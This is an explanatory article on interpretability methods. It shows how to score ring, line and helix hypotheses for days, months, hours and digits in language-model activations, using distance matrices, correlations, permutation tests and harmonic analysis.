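# Testing ring, line and helix hypotheses for days, months, hours and digits in language model activations

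## What is compared when a predicted shape is tested against a model's activations?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. To make each prediction, it turns the preceding words into long lists of numbers and reworks those lists in many steps. Researchers can copy out the numbers at any step to study them. Each list fixes a point in space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map and three fix a point in a room. The seven days of the week therefore give seven points, and researchers can test whether those points lie in a row, in a circle or in no order.

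Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circular order inside two open language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Other groups have reported helices for numbers, as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim recount in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). Much of the evidence comes from inspecting pictures made with principal component analysis, which reduces thousands of dimensions to the few along which the points spread most. A more checkable method is to calculate how far apart a given shape would put every pair of days, then compare those distances with the ones in the model. *Context Is King* (2026) used this method to score eight language models against a ring, though it acknowledges that this is not the standard tool in the subfield. Models with higher scores also showed cleaner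 circles in their pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The three shapes tested for days, months, hours and digits are a ring, a line and a helix. In a ring, the last item is as close to the first as any two neighbours are to each other, as with 12 and 1 on a clock face. In a line, items that are further apart in the sequence are also further apart in space, so the two ends are the farthest apart. A helix goes round while advancing steadily, like a spiral staircase, so each full turn ends directly above an earlier step, near it but higher up. Whole numbers are the natural candidate for a helix because 13 follows 12 in size and shares its last digit with 3.

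### From sentences to centroids

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers), which changes as it passes through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model that Gupta and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 320 activations. The researcher has to specify which of these to compare with the predicted shape.

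The choice of token matters because, in models of this kind, an activation can reflect only its own token and those before it. In "On Monday, she missed her train", the activation at "Monday" can reflect only the words "On Monday", while the activation at the full stop can reflect the whole sentence. *Beyond Language* (2026) calls reading the last token standard for this reason. The weekday token is a more direct place to study how the model represents the day itself.

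A single sentence containing "Monday" is not enough, because its activation also carries information about the rest of the wording. Gupta and colleagues therefore wrote 20 sentence templates that would suit any day and filled each with all seven days, making 140 prompts. They then averaged the 20 activations for each day, taken at the same layer and token, which left seven centroids, one per day. Averaging hides much of the variation within each day. Gupta and colleagues found that in ordinary web text, activations for a single weekday scatter around their centre by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.90 of a radius apart.

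### From centroids to a measured matrix

This invented example of the next step uses the four seasons and activations with two numbers instead of thousands. Two prompts about spring give (0, 2) and (2, 0), so the centroid of spring is (1, 1). The other centroids are (1, 4) for summer, (5, 4) for autumn and (5, 1) for winter.

Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance: subtract the two vectors number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. From spring to autumn that is √(4² + 3²) = 5. Doing this for every pair gives the measured matrix:

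| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Summer | 3 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Autumn | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Winter | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The diagonal holds only zeros, since every season is at distance 0 from itself, and the lower half mirrors the upper. The six entries above the diagonal contain all the information. Including the zeros would make the match look better than it is, because every predicted matrix has zeros in the same places. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) therefore turns the upper triangle into a list before making comparisons. With N items, the list has N(N − 1)/2 entries: 21 for the seven days, 45 for the ten digits, 66 for the twelve months and 276 for the 24 hours.

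Cosine distance is the common alternative. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, as seen from the origin of the space:

1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries), and |a| and |b| are the vectors' lengths. Cosine distance depends only on the vectors' directions. In the toy case, spring (1, 1) and autumn (5, 4) point in almost the same direction, so their cosine distance is about 0.006, the smallest of the six pairs, although no pair is farther apart in Euclidean distance.

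On real data, the two distance measures often lead to the same conclusion. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) used both to measure distances between numbers in six language models and reached the same conclusion with each. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) repeated its tests of word meaning with both and got nearly identical results. Neither study was about rings, though, and the toy case shows that the two measures can disagree.

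### From a theory to a predicted matrix

Comparing distance tables comes from neuroscience, where *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method under that name. A brain scanner records thousands of small volumes of tissue, an electrode records single cells, and a computer model has artificial units, and nobody knows which of these correspond to which. Comparing distances between stimuli avoids having to match them. If a brain and a model have both processed the same pictures, each yields a table with one row and one column per picture, and the two tables can be compared directly. Kriegeskorte and coworkers used this method to compare human brain scans with single-cell recordings from monkeys, as *Representational maps in the brain* describes. In this literature the table is called a representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM.

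Researchers can also fill in a table without measuring anything, using a theory that implies how far apart things should be. The result is a predicted matrix (a "model RDM" or "template" in the papers). Papadimitriou and Prince started from the theory that a model's vocabulary is sorted by part of speech and entered 0 for two words of the same class and 1 for two words of different classes. Cacioli started from the theory that numbers lie on a logarithmic scale and entered the difference of their logarithms, so 4 and 8 are as far apart as 8 and 16.

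Under a simple ring hypothesis, the distance between two seasons is the number of steps between them by the shorter way round the year, while under a line hypothesis it is the number of steps between them in a list from spring to winter.

| Pair | Measured | Ring | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring–summer | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Spring–autumn | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Spring–winter | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Summer–autumn | 4 | 1 | 1 |
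| Summer–winter | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Autumn–winter | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Only the pair spring–winter separates the two predictions.

### Scoring the match

The score has to measure whether pairs that are far apart in one column are also far apart in the other. The distances themselves can be on different scales, as they are here, where the measured ones run from 3 to 5 and the ring's from 1 to 2. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* uses the street plans of Madison and São Paulo to show that two cities can have similar layouts even if their areas are very different.

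Pearson correlation does this using deviations, meaning how far each value lies above or below its column's average. The measured distances average 4 and the ring's average 4/3. Multiplying the two deviations for each pair and adding the six products gives 2. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations, √(4 × 4/3) or about 2.31, gives a correlation of 0.87. A correlation of 1 means that one column is a stretched or shifted copy of the other, 0 that they have no straight-line relation, and −1 that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The same calculation for the line gives 0.55.

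Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. The smallest distance gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied distances share their average rank. In the toy case, the ring's score stays at 0.87 when Spearman replaces Pearson. The line's score rises to 0.65 because ranking shrinks the one large value that the line gets wrong. Squaring every measured distance would raise the ring's Pearson score from 0.87 to 0.90 but leave its Spearman score unchanged. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) recommend rank correlations whenever a theory predicts the order of the distances but not their exact size. Ring predictions contain many ties, and for such predictions Nili and colleagues prefer Kendall's tau-a, a different rank measure, because Spearman can favour a cruder theory over the true one.

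Kernel alignment makes the same comparison using similarities instead of distances. It computes a table of inner products between the activations, usually after subtracting their mean, and measures how closely this table matches a table of predicted similarities. Once the mean is subtracted, the inner products and the squared Euclidean distances contain the same information, so the two methods differ in how they weight the pairs.

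A permutation test checks whether a score of 0.87 could be luck without assuming that the entries in the list are independent, as the textbook significance test for a correlation does. The entries are not independent because the distances share centroids. Monday's centroid enters into 6 of the 21 distances between days, so one odd centroid shifts all six. The permutation test shuffles the labels of the predicted matrix, moving rows and columns together so that the result is still a ring, with its items in a different order. It then recomputes the score, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real order. *Beyond Language* uses 1,000 shuffles, and Cacioli uses 10,000.

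Four seasons have only 24 orders, so all of them can be tried. Eight give the ring the same 0.87, because rotating or reversing a ring doesn't change its distances. The p-value is therefore 8/24, or one in three, and four items are too few for it to go any lower, however ring-like the measured matrix is. Seven days have 5,040 orders, 14 of which leave the ring unchanged, so the p-value can fall to 1 in 360. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, but made their software require 20 because the test hadn't been validated on small sets. Of the concepts here, only the hours have that many items.

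### Why a good score does not pick a shape

In the toy case the line also has a p-value of 8/24, so the labels matter to the same degree under either hypothesis. Label shuffling tests only whether the labels matter, and Nili and colleagues warn against using it to decide which hypothesis is better.

More items do not remove the problem, because the shapes agree on most pairs. If distance is the number of steps the shorter way round on a ring and the number of steps along the list on a line, the two are identical for every pair up to half a cycle apart in the list. That covers 15 of the 21 pairs of days, 51 of the 66 pairs of months and 210 of the 276 pairs of hours. Only the wrap-around pairs, such as Monday and Sunday, distinguish a ring from a line, and a correlation over all pairs mixes these few with the many on which the shapes agree. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*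 (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) distinguishes the geometry of a set of points (all the distances) from its topology (which points are neighbours). Topologically, a ring of days differs from a line only by the link between Sunday and Monday.

A helix is an intermediate shape between a line and a ring. It is nearly a line when stretched far enough along its axis and becomes a ring when flattened. Engels and colleagues mention an example in GPT-2, where an earlier researcher had found that the vectors for a token's position in the text form a helix, which looks like a circle when viewed along its axis.

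A high score shows that the measured distances have something in common with the prediction, which Nili and colleagues call "a very low bar" for a theory. They address this by scoring several theories on the same data. Papadimitriou and Prince likewise interpret their correlations as comparisons between hypotheses, not as absolute measures of how strongly a model encodes something.

Such a comparison can be close, as it was in Cacioli's study of the numbers from 4 to 20. The study averaged activations over four sentences for each number and scored the 136 pairwise distances against rival predictions. These included a plain logarithmic scale and the same scale with a gap between 9 and 10, which added a fixed distance between any one-digit and any two-digit number. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the plain scale reached a Spearman correlation of 0.921 at its best layer, which would look strong on its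 own, but the scale with the gap reached 0.940. The permutation tests were significant at every layer in the main analysis. Cacioli's evidence for the gap is instead that the scale with it scored higher at all 17 of those layers, by 0.023 on average, and that the study found no such advantage for a control at 15, where the number of digits does not change.

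## What matrix does a ring predict for days, months and hours?

Engels and colleagues searched for any concept that takes up more than one dimension, without starting from the calendar. The days and months were among the few they could interpret, and the circles these formed made the ring a serious hypothesis.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a large dictionary of vectors and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalises every extra vector in the sum. Two dictionary vectors could span the plane of a circle, but then nearly every point would need both. The penalty is lower if many vectors are spread around the circle and each point uses only those near it. Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial circles and found that the vectors did spread out in this way when the dictionary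 had ten vectors. Neighbouring vectors on a circle point in similar directions, so clustering the dictionary by cosine similarity should group the vectors of one circle together.

They sorted about 25,000 dictionary vectors from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations from that cluster's vectors alone and plotted the principal components. They inspected about half of the GPT-2 clusters by eye, and about 2,000 of some 2,700 clusters from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. The circles usually showed best in the second and third components. The first component tracked how strongly the cluster responded, so the full shape is closer to a cone than to a flat ring.

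Judging plots by eye is subjective, so Engels and colleagues also computed two numbers for each cluster. The separability index measures whether a flat cloud of points is really two unrelated quantities, such as latitude and longitude. To compute it, they rotated the cloud through 1,000 angles, measured how much one coordinate reveals about the other (their mutual information) at each angle, and kept the lowest value. The mixture index measures whether the cloud is two features that never occur together. It is the largest share of the points that fits in a narrow straight band. A ring should have a high separability index and a low mixture index, because one coordinate always narrows down the other and no narrow band holds most of the points. When clusters were ranked on the two numbers combined, the GPT-2 clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000. Months fell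 to 105th when the numbers were combined in another way.

Neither index measures roundness or calendar order, so a horseshoe with a wide gap between Sunday and Monday could score well on both. The evidence for order came from the pictures.

### Arcs, chords and squared chords

Number the n items from 0 to n − 1. The ring distance used earlier for the seasons is the arc distance:

d = min(|i − j|, n − |i − j|)

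The chord distance is the straight-line distance between two items when n items are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Two items d steps apart form an angle of 2πd/n at the centre. Halving that angle gives two right-angled triangles, each with a side of length sin(πd/n) along the chord, so the chord's length is 2 sin(πd/n). Its square is 4 sin²(πd/n), which equals 2 − 2 cos(2πd/n).

These are the distances from Monday:

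| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Chord | 0 | 0.87 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 1.95 | 1.56 | 0.87 |
| Squared chord | 0 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 2.45 | 0.75 |

Each day's row is the previous day's row shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A matrix with this pattern is circulant.

The matrix a ring predicts depends on the distance measure. If the centroids lie on a perfect circle, their Euclidean distances are proportional to the chord lengths. Their cosine distances are proportional to the squared chord lengths if the circle is centred on the origin or shifted from it perpendicular to the circle's plane. All the centroids then have the same length, so the squared chord between any two depends only on the cosine of the angle between them.

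No arrangement of points in any number of dimensions has Euclidean distances proportional to the arcs. If the distance from Monday to Wednesday equals the distance from Monday to Tuesday plus the distance from Tuesday to Wednesday, then Tuesday lies on the straight segment between them. The same holds for every run of three days, so all seven would have to lie on one line, and Sunday could not be next to Monday. The arc matrix is best read as predicting which pairs are farther apart than others.

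Arc, chord and squared chord all increase together from d = 0 to half a cycle, so they put the pairs in the same order with the same ties. A score that uses only ranks, such as Spearman's correlation or Kendall's tau-a, is therefore the same for all three. Pearson's correlation differs slightly between them. Over the 21 pairs of days, arcs correlate with chords at 0.987 and with squared chords at 0.998. Over the 66 pairs of months, the figures are 0.973 and 0.991. A model whose months formed a perfect circle would thus score 1 against the chord matrix and 0.973 against the arc matrix. Ordinary noise in the measured distances could easily hide a gap of that size.

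Even Pearson's correlation cannot distinguish the arc and chord versions for the four seasons in the earlier example. Four items on a ring have only two possible separations, so each version has only two distances, and both versions put the same pairs farther apart. One version is therefore a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Telling arcs from chords requires at least six items.

### Arc distance from a "next" operation

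The arc matrix also follows from a description of the calendar without geometry. The description has n states and an operation, "next", that leads from each state to exactly one other. Repeating "next" from any state first returns to that state after n steps. For days, n is 7, and "next" leads from Sunday to Monday. The distance between two states is the fewest steps from one to the other, using either "next" or its reverse, "previous".

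Going forwards from i to j takes f steps, where f is the remainder when j − i is divided by n. Going backwards takes n − f steps. The arc distance is the smaller of the two numbers.

Including the reverse operation, "previous", is an assumption that needs defending, since people usually recite the days forwards. Without it, Sunday to Monday takes one step and Monday to Sunday takes six. A measured matrix cannot show that difference, because the distance between two centroids is the same in both directions. Averaging the two directions would lose the order of the days. If going from one item to another in a cycle of n takes f steps, returning takes n − f, so the average is always n/2, or 3.5 steps for any two different days. Someone who expects a ring from "next" alone is implicitly counting steps in the shorter direction.

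A model with only seven states and a "next" operation has nothing between one day and the next, but Mistral 7B does seem to represent points in between. Engels and colleagues gave it phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the weekday circle. The early phrases lay towards the previous day and the late ones towards the following day. A continuous circle accounts for these intermediate positions, but a matrix built from the seven days alone doesn't show the difference between a continuous circle and the seven-state model.

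### The ring as a family of matrices

So far the items have gone round the circle once per cycle, but they could also go round twice. Doubling each day's angle changes the order round the circle to Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. This is the second harmonic of the week. In general, the k-th harmonic puts item j at the angle 2πkj/n, so two items d steps apart have a squared distance of 4 sin²(πkd/n).

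An activation has thousands of dimensions, so a model can hold several harmonics at once, each in its own plane at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem the squared distances add up:

D²(d) = w₁ · 4 sin²(πd/n) + w₂ · 4 sin²(2πd/n) + w₃ · 4 sin²(3πd/n) + …

Each weight w is the squared radius of that harmonic's circle. The sum stops at k = n/2, or just below it when n is odd, because higher harmonics repeat the earlier ones. That leaves three harmonics for days, six for months and twelve for hours. For the days they are:

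| Steps apart | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 3.80 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.45 | 3.80 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 3 | 3.80 | 0.75 | 2.45 | 7 |

For the days, a matrix of squared distances that depends only on cyclic separation has three free numbers, one for each possible separation. The columns for the three harmonics are linearly independent, so some set of weights reproduces any such matrix exactly, and the same argument works for any n. Points with those distances exist only if no weight is negative. If the arcs 1, 2 and 3 are Euclidean distances, their squares are 1, 4 and 9, which require a weight of about −0.51 on the second harmonic, so no such points exist. If 1, 2 and 3 are instead the squared distances, the weights are 0.72, 0.04 and 0.09, so the arrangement is possible and is mostly an ordinary ring.

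In the last column of the table, the harmonics have equal weights. Every pair of days then has the same squared distance, so the distances don't reflect the order of the days. (When n is even, the harmonic k = n/2 alternates between two points on a line. It fills one dimension instead of two, so it takes half the weight of the others.) Distances that depend only on cyclic separation are therefore not enough to define a ring, since seven unrelated words at equal distances would also meet that condition.

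A ring is recognisable because its first harmonic outweighs the rest. For days, if only the first two harmonics are present, distance grows with separation as long as w₂ is below about 0.445w₁. Above that, days three steps apart are closer than days two steps apart, so the rank order no longer matches the arc matrix.

A clear ring can also have an equal share of every harmonic added to it, which adds the same constant to all squared distances between different points. This constant doesn't affect rank correlations or correlations computed on squared distances. It does affect Pearson's correlation on plain Euclidean distances, because after the square root is taken, the constant increases small distances more than large ones.

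### Why text could produce these harmonics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the family's weights from how often words appear near each other. Its proofs concern word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that learns one fixed vector per word from counts of nearby word pairs.

Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which i and j occur close together. The normalised co-occurrence of the two words is

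M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

Each entry of M is zero if the two words appear together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they appear together more often. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that the inner products of embeddings of this kind approximately reproduce M, given enough dimensions. A pattern in M therefore also appears in the geometry of the vectors.

The pattern that matters here is a symmetry. Suppose that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February meet as readily as November and December. Then M(i, j) = C(d) for some function C, and M is circulant. Multiplying a circulant matrix by a wave that goes round k times per cycle returns the same wave, scaled by

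λₖ = C(0) + C(1) cos(2πk/n) + C(2) cos(4πk/n) + … + C(n − 1) cos(2πk(n − 1)/n)

The waves are thus the principal components. For a single cycle of n words, Proposition 1 gives word j the coordinates

√(2λₖ/n) · cos(2πkj/n) and √(2λₖ/n) · sin(2πkj/n)

for each harmonic k (apart from k = n/2, which has only one coordinate). These are the circles of the previous section, now with a radius that anyone can compute from a corpus. The squared distance between two words is simpler still: it equals 2[C(0) − C(d)].

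Corollary 2 adds an assumption about how C falls off. Let the association between two months shrink by a constant factor q with each extra month, and count every way round the year, since "January" near "April" may refer to this January or the next. The weights are then proportional to

1 / (1 − 2q cos(2πk/n) + q²)

which falls as k rises. For a large number of items, Karkada and colleagues give the radius as proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²k²)), where σ is the range of the association on a scale that makes the whole cycle 2 units long.

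With an invented value of q = 0.5, months one to six steps apart lie at distances of 1.00, 1.22, 1.32, 1.37, 1.39 and 1.39, and the second harmonic has about half the weight of the first. Rank correlation with the arc matrix is still 1, but Pearson's correlation is only 0.89 with arcs and 0.96 with chords. The example has no noise and is exactly cyclic, so Pearson's correlation is below 1 only because the researcher chose the wrong member of the family for comparison. As q approaches 1, the second harmonic's weight falls to 0.27 of the first's. As q approaches 0, all the harmonics become equal and the months become equidistant.

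Real text fits the assumption fairly well. Karkada and colleagues counted how often words occurred within 16 words of each other in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. For the months, the counts followed the predicted curve closely except on the diagonal of M, which holds each month's association with itself. A uniform error on the diagonal changes every λ by the same amount, so it does not change the order of the harmonics. In the distances, this error appears as the constant described above.

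In Gemma 2 2B, a modern language model, prompts of the form "The month of the year is January" also produced a circle of months, with a table of inner products close to the predicted one. This agreement is empirical and does not follow from the proofs. Even for word embeddings, the theory usually gets the absolute size of the circles wrong, because M in real text has many negative eigenvalues and the simplest version of the theory assumes none. The theory appears to predict the relative sizes of the harmonics better, and a correlation depends only on those.

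"May" is an exception because it is also an ordinary verb, which distorts its place among the word embeddings. The researchers left it out when they computed the principal components. Given the bare month names, Gemma 2 2B showed the same distortion at every layer. When the prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the distortion faded over successive layers.

In word embeddings, at least, the circle of months reflects seasonal vocabulary as well as texts that list the months in order. For example, "ski" appears often near "December", and "beach" near "August". When Karkada and colleagues removed all month–month associations from the co-occurrence table, the circle survived in embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

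*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from cycles to other kinds of symmetry. The transformations that leave the co-occurrences unchanged determine the possible wave patterns, and the patterns' weights depend on the text. For the 24 major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, the transformations are shifting a chord up or down in pitch and turning it upside down, and the chords lie on two interleaved circles of twelve. For stars, the transformations are rotations of the sky.

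Storan and colleagues use the months as a check on a known case. In a much smaller corpus of 17 million words from Wikipedia, the interval between two months accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in their co-occurrence. The first harmonic should advance by 30 degrees a month and the second by 60, and the median steps were 31 and 66. Across both circles, the average cosine similarity between a month's predicted and actual position was 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. Together, the two harmonics also explain why the months form a saddle, like a Pringles crisp, when plotted in three dimensions.

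Karkada and colleagues treat sequences with two ends, such as historical years, by a separate formula. It belongs with the line.

### Hours: one cycle or two

Hours have two natural cycles. On a 24-hour ring, 3:00 and 15:00 are as far apart as any two hours can be. On a 12-hour ring, which is the face of an ordinary clock, they are the same point. The 12-hour ring is the second harmonic of the 24-hour one, so a model with both has a squared distance of

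w₁ · 4 sin²(πd/24) + w₂ · 4 sin²(πd/12)

With both weights set to 1, the squared distances from 3:00 are:

| From 3:00 to | 24-hour ring | 12-hour ring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:00 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 6:00 | 0.59 | 2.00 | 2.59 |
| 9:00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 15:00 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

In the combined version, 3:00 is closer to 15:00 than to 9:00. With only these two harmonics, the distance between two times dips when they are twelve hours apart if w₂ exceeds about a quarter of w₁.

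The test for a 12-hour pattern is a dip in the distance between hours twelve apart, because a second harmonic alone is weak evidence. By Corollary 2, any cycle in which association fades steadily with the interval has a second harmonic, even a day that nobody has ever divided into a.m. and p.m. In that case the higher harmonics cancel the dip, and hours twelve apart remain the farthest from each other. A real 12-hour pattern strengthens all the even harmonics and weakens the odd ones.

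An a.m./p.m. label can also combine the two cycles. This version adds a constant to the squared distance on the 12-hour ring whenever one hour is a.m. and the other is p.m. Again, 3:00 and 15:00 are near each other but distinct. Unlike the sum of two rings, this matrix puts 11:00 and 12:00 farther apart than 10:00 and 11:00, because 11:00 is a.m. and 12:00 is p.m. Distance no longer depends on cyclic separation alone, so no choice of harmonics reproduces the matrix.

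Suppose we add the move "switch between a.m. and p.m." to "next hour" and "previous hour". The fewest steps from 3:00 to 15:00 then falls from twelve to one, and no two hours are more than six steps apart. Which variant suits a given model may depend on the wording of the prompts, since "3 p.m." contains the clock-face number and "15:00" does not.

### Months and seasons, weekdays and weekends

For months, the first addition to consider is the half-year harmonic, which brings March close to September. Corollary 2 predicts this harmonic with a smaller radius than the yearly one, and Storan and colleagues found it in their corpus.

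Grouping months by season predicts a block matrix, with 0 for two months in the same season and 1 for any other pair. If winter runs from December to February, the distance from January to February is 0 but the distance from February to March is 1. A cyclically symmetric matrix would give both pairs the same distance, since each is one month apart. Still, the block matrix has a Pearson correlation of 0.57 with the arc matrix, because months in the same season are always close together in the year. A model that represented the months only as four unordered groups would therefore look moderately ring-like. The twelve pairs of neighbouring months help to separate the two hypotheses, since eight fall within a season and four cross a boundary.

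Engels and colleagues found that season words in Mistral 7B lay on the same circle as the months rather than in separate groups. "Winter" fell between December and January, and "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday on the days' circle.

That does not rule out a weekend effect among the days. Suppose Saturday and Sunday are shifted by a distance b perpendicular to the ring. The squared distance grows by b² for the 10 pairs that combine a weekday with a weekend day and is unchanged for the other 11. With a ring of radius 1 and b = 1, the squared distance for Sunday–Monday rises from 0.75 to 1.75, while Saturday–Sunday stays at 0.75.

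The 0-or-1 weekend matrix is nearly unrelated to the ring's arc matrix (Pearson correlation 0.23), but its correlation with distance along a line from Monday to Sunday is 0.53, because the weekend comes at the end of that line. A researcher who leaves the weekend out of the prediction could therefore mistake a ring with a displaced weekend for a line.

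## What matrix does a line predict, and why can a line look like a ring?

A ring can be mistaken for a line. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a sequence with two separate ends can look like a ring with a gap when plotted in two dimensions.

If the items are numbered from 1 to n, the plain line matrix, used earlier for the seasons, has the entry |i − j| for items i and j. If the week starts on Monday, Monday's row is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Unlike arc distances, these can be exact Euclidean distances, because equally spaced points on a straight line have them. The plain line is the natural guess if each step in the list adds the same distance, however far apart two items already are.

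There are two common ways to compress it. The logarithmic matrix has entries |log i − log j|, so equal ratios give equal distances. It suits quantities such as counts and durations, where the step from 1 to 2 matters more than the step from 101 to 102.

The saturating matrix follows from the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which the squared distance between two words is 2[C(0) − C(d)]. If the association C fades exponentially along the list, this becomes

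D² = 2(1 − exp(−d/s))

where d = |i − j| and s is the number of steps over which similarity falls to about 37 per cent. Distances grow quickly at first and then level off at √2. This is the natural guess if the activations reflect which words appear near each other in text. Once two items are so far apart that they hardly share any contexts, moving them further apart changes little.

The table compares the three for a list of five items, with s = 1.44 so that similarity halves at each step.

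| Pair | Plain | Logarithmic | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| 1 and 5 | 4 | 1.61 | 1.37 |

The plain and saturating matrices put the pairs in the same order, so rank correlations can't distinguish them, but Pearson's correlation can. It is 0.90 between the two matrices over the 21 pairs of days for this value of s. The logarithmic matrix orders the pairs differently because its distances also depend on where in the list each pair lies.

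Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) add a semicircle to the candidates in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*. They put the items on a scale from 0 to 1 and give two items δ apart the distance 2 sin(πδ/2), the chord between two points on half a circle. The ends are still the farthest apart, and the distances again have the same rank order as on the plain line.

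A logarithm also needs a zero point. The digits 0 to 9 have no logarithmic matrix unless the researcher drops 0 or adds 1 to every digit. For years, counting from the year 0 makes the logarithm almost pointless, since the step from 1998 to 1999 is only 5 per cent shorter than the step from 1900 to 1901. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, instead measured years from a reference year R. For two years on the same side of R, their distance is

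|log|R − i| − log|R − j||

and for years on opposite sides they add the two logarithms. With R = 2025, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly five times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The formula breaks down close to R: it puts 2024 and 2026 at distance 0, and 2025 itself has no logarithm. Adding 1 before taking each logarithm would repair both.

Li and colleagues asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. The reference version predicted the ratings best in most models. When the same figures were labelled as numbers instead of years, the plain logarithm did best in most models. The right compression may therefore depend on how the items are described in the prompt. But the models wrote out these ratings, and distances between activations need not match them. Tiblias and colleagues found a logarithmic line for durations in activations, but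 they caution that the logarithmic spacing of their durations could have produced it.

### Where to cut the week

Unlike a ring, a line through the days needs a starting point. It can start on any of the seven days, so there are seven line hypotheses for the week, twelve for the months and twenty-four for the hours. Reversing a plain line doesn't change the matrix it predicts, but reversing a logarithmic line does, because the long steps move to the other end. The week therefore has fourteen logarithmic line hypotheses.

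The matrix a line predicts depends strongly on where the week is cut. Moving Sunday from the end of the week to the beginning changes only its six distances to the other days, yet the Monday-first and Sunday-first matrices have a Pearson correlation of 0.25. The correlation is 0.04 for cuts two days apart and 0.01 for cuts three days apart. If a model's days lay on a line from Thursday to Wednesday, there would be almost no support for a Monday-first line.

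For dates, Tiblias and colleagues set 1 January to 0 and 31 December to 1. This is the obvious choice among 365 possible starting days, and a poor score for it would not rule out a line that starts in September, like the school year.

A researcher can try all seven cuts for the week and keep the best, but this gives the line seven chances to fit and the ring only one. A fair permutation test also tries all seven cuts on every shuffle and keeps the best. The smallest possible p-value is then 1 in 360, the same as for the ring. If the researcher fixes a single cut in advance, it is 1 in 2,520, since only the original order and its reverse give the same line.

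Averaging lines with different cuts can also produce a ring. If two days are three steps apart by the shorter way round the week, four of the seven cuts put them at distance 3 and the other three put them at distance 4. For days d steps apart, the average over all seven cuts is 2d(7 − d)/7, which is 1.71 for neighbours, 2.86 for days two steps apart and 3.43 for days three steps apart. These are the distances of a ring. If several models each arranged the days in a line, with the cuts spread evenly over the week, averaging their distance matrices would therefore produce a ring even though none of the models had one.

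### The horseshoe effect

A single line can also look like a ring, without any averaging. Take five items, A to E, with the saturating distances from the table: 1.00 for neighbours, then 1.22, 1.32 and finally 1.37 between A and E. Principal component analysis gives them these coordinates:

| Component | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.62 | −0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.43 | −0.15 | −0.56 | −0.15 | 0.43 |
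| 3 | 0.29 | −0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | −0.29 |

The first component runs from one end of the list to the other, because the points spread most in that direction. Its steps get shorter towards the ends, from 0.48 between B and C to 0.14 between A and B, because the distances have levelled off and A cannot be much farther from E than from D. But A and B are still 1.00 apart, so the rest of that distance must lie along other components. Much of it lies along the second component, which separates the ends from the middle and so puts A and E on the same side.

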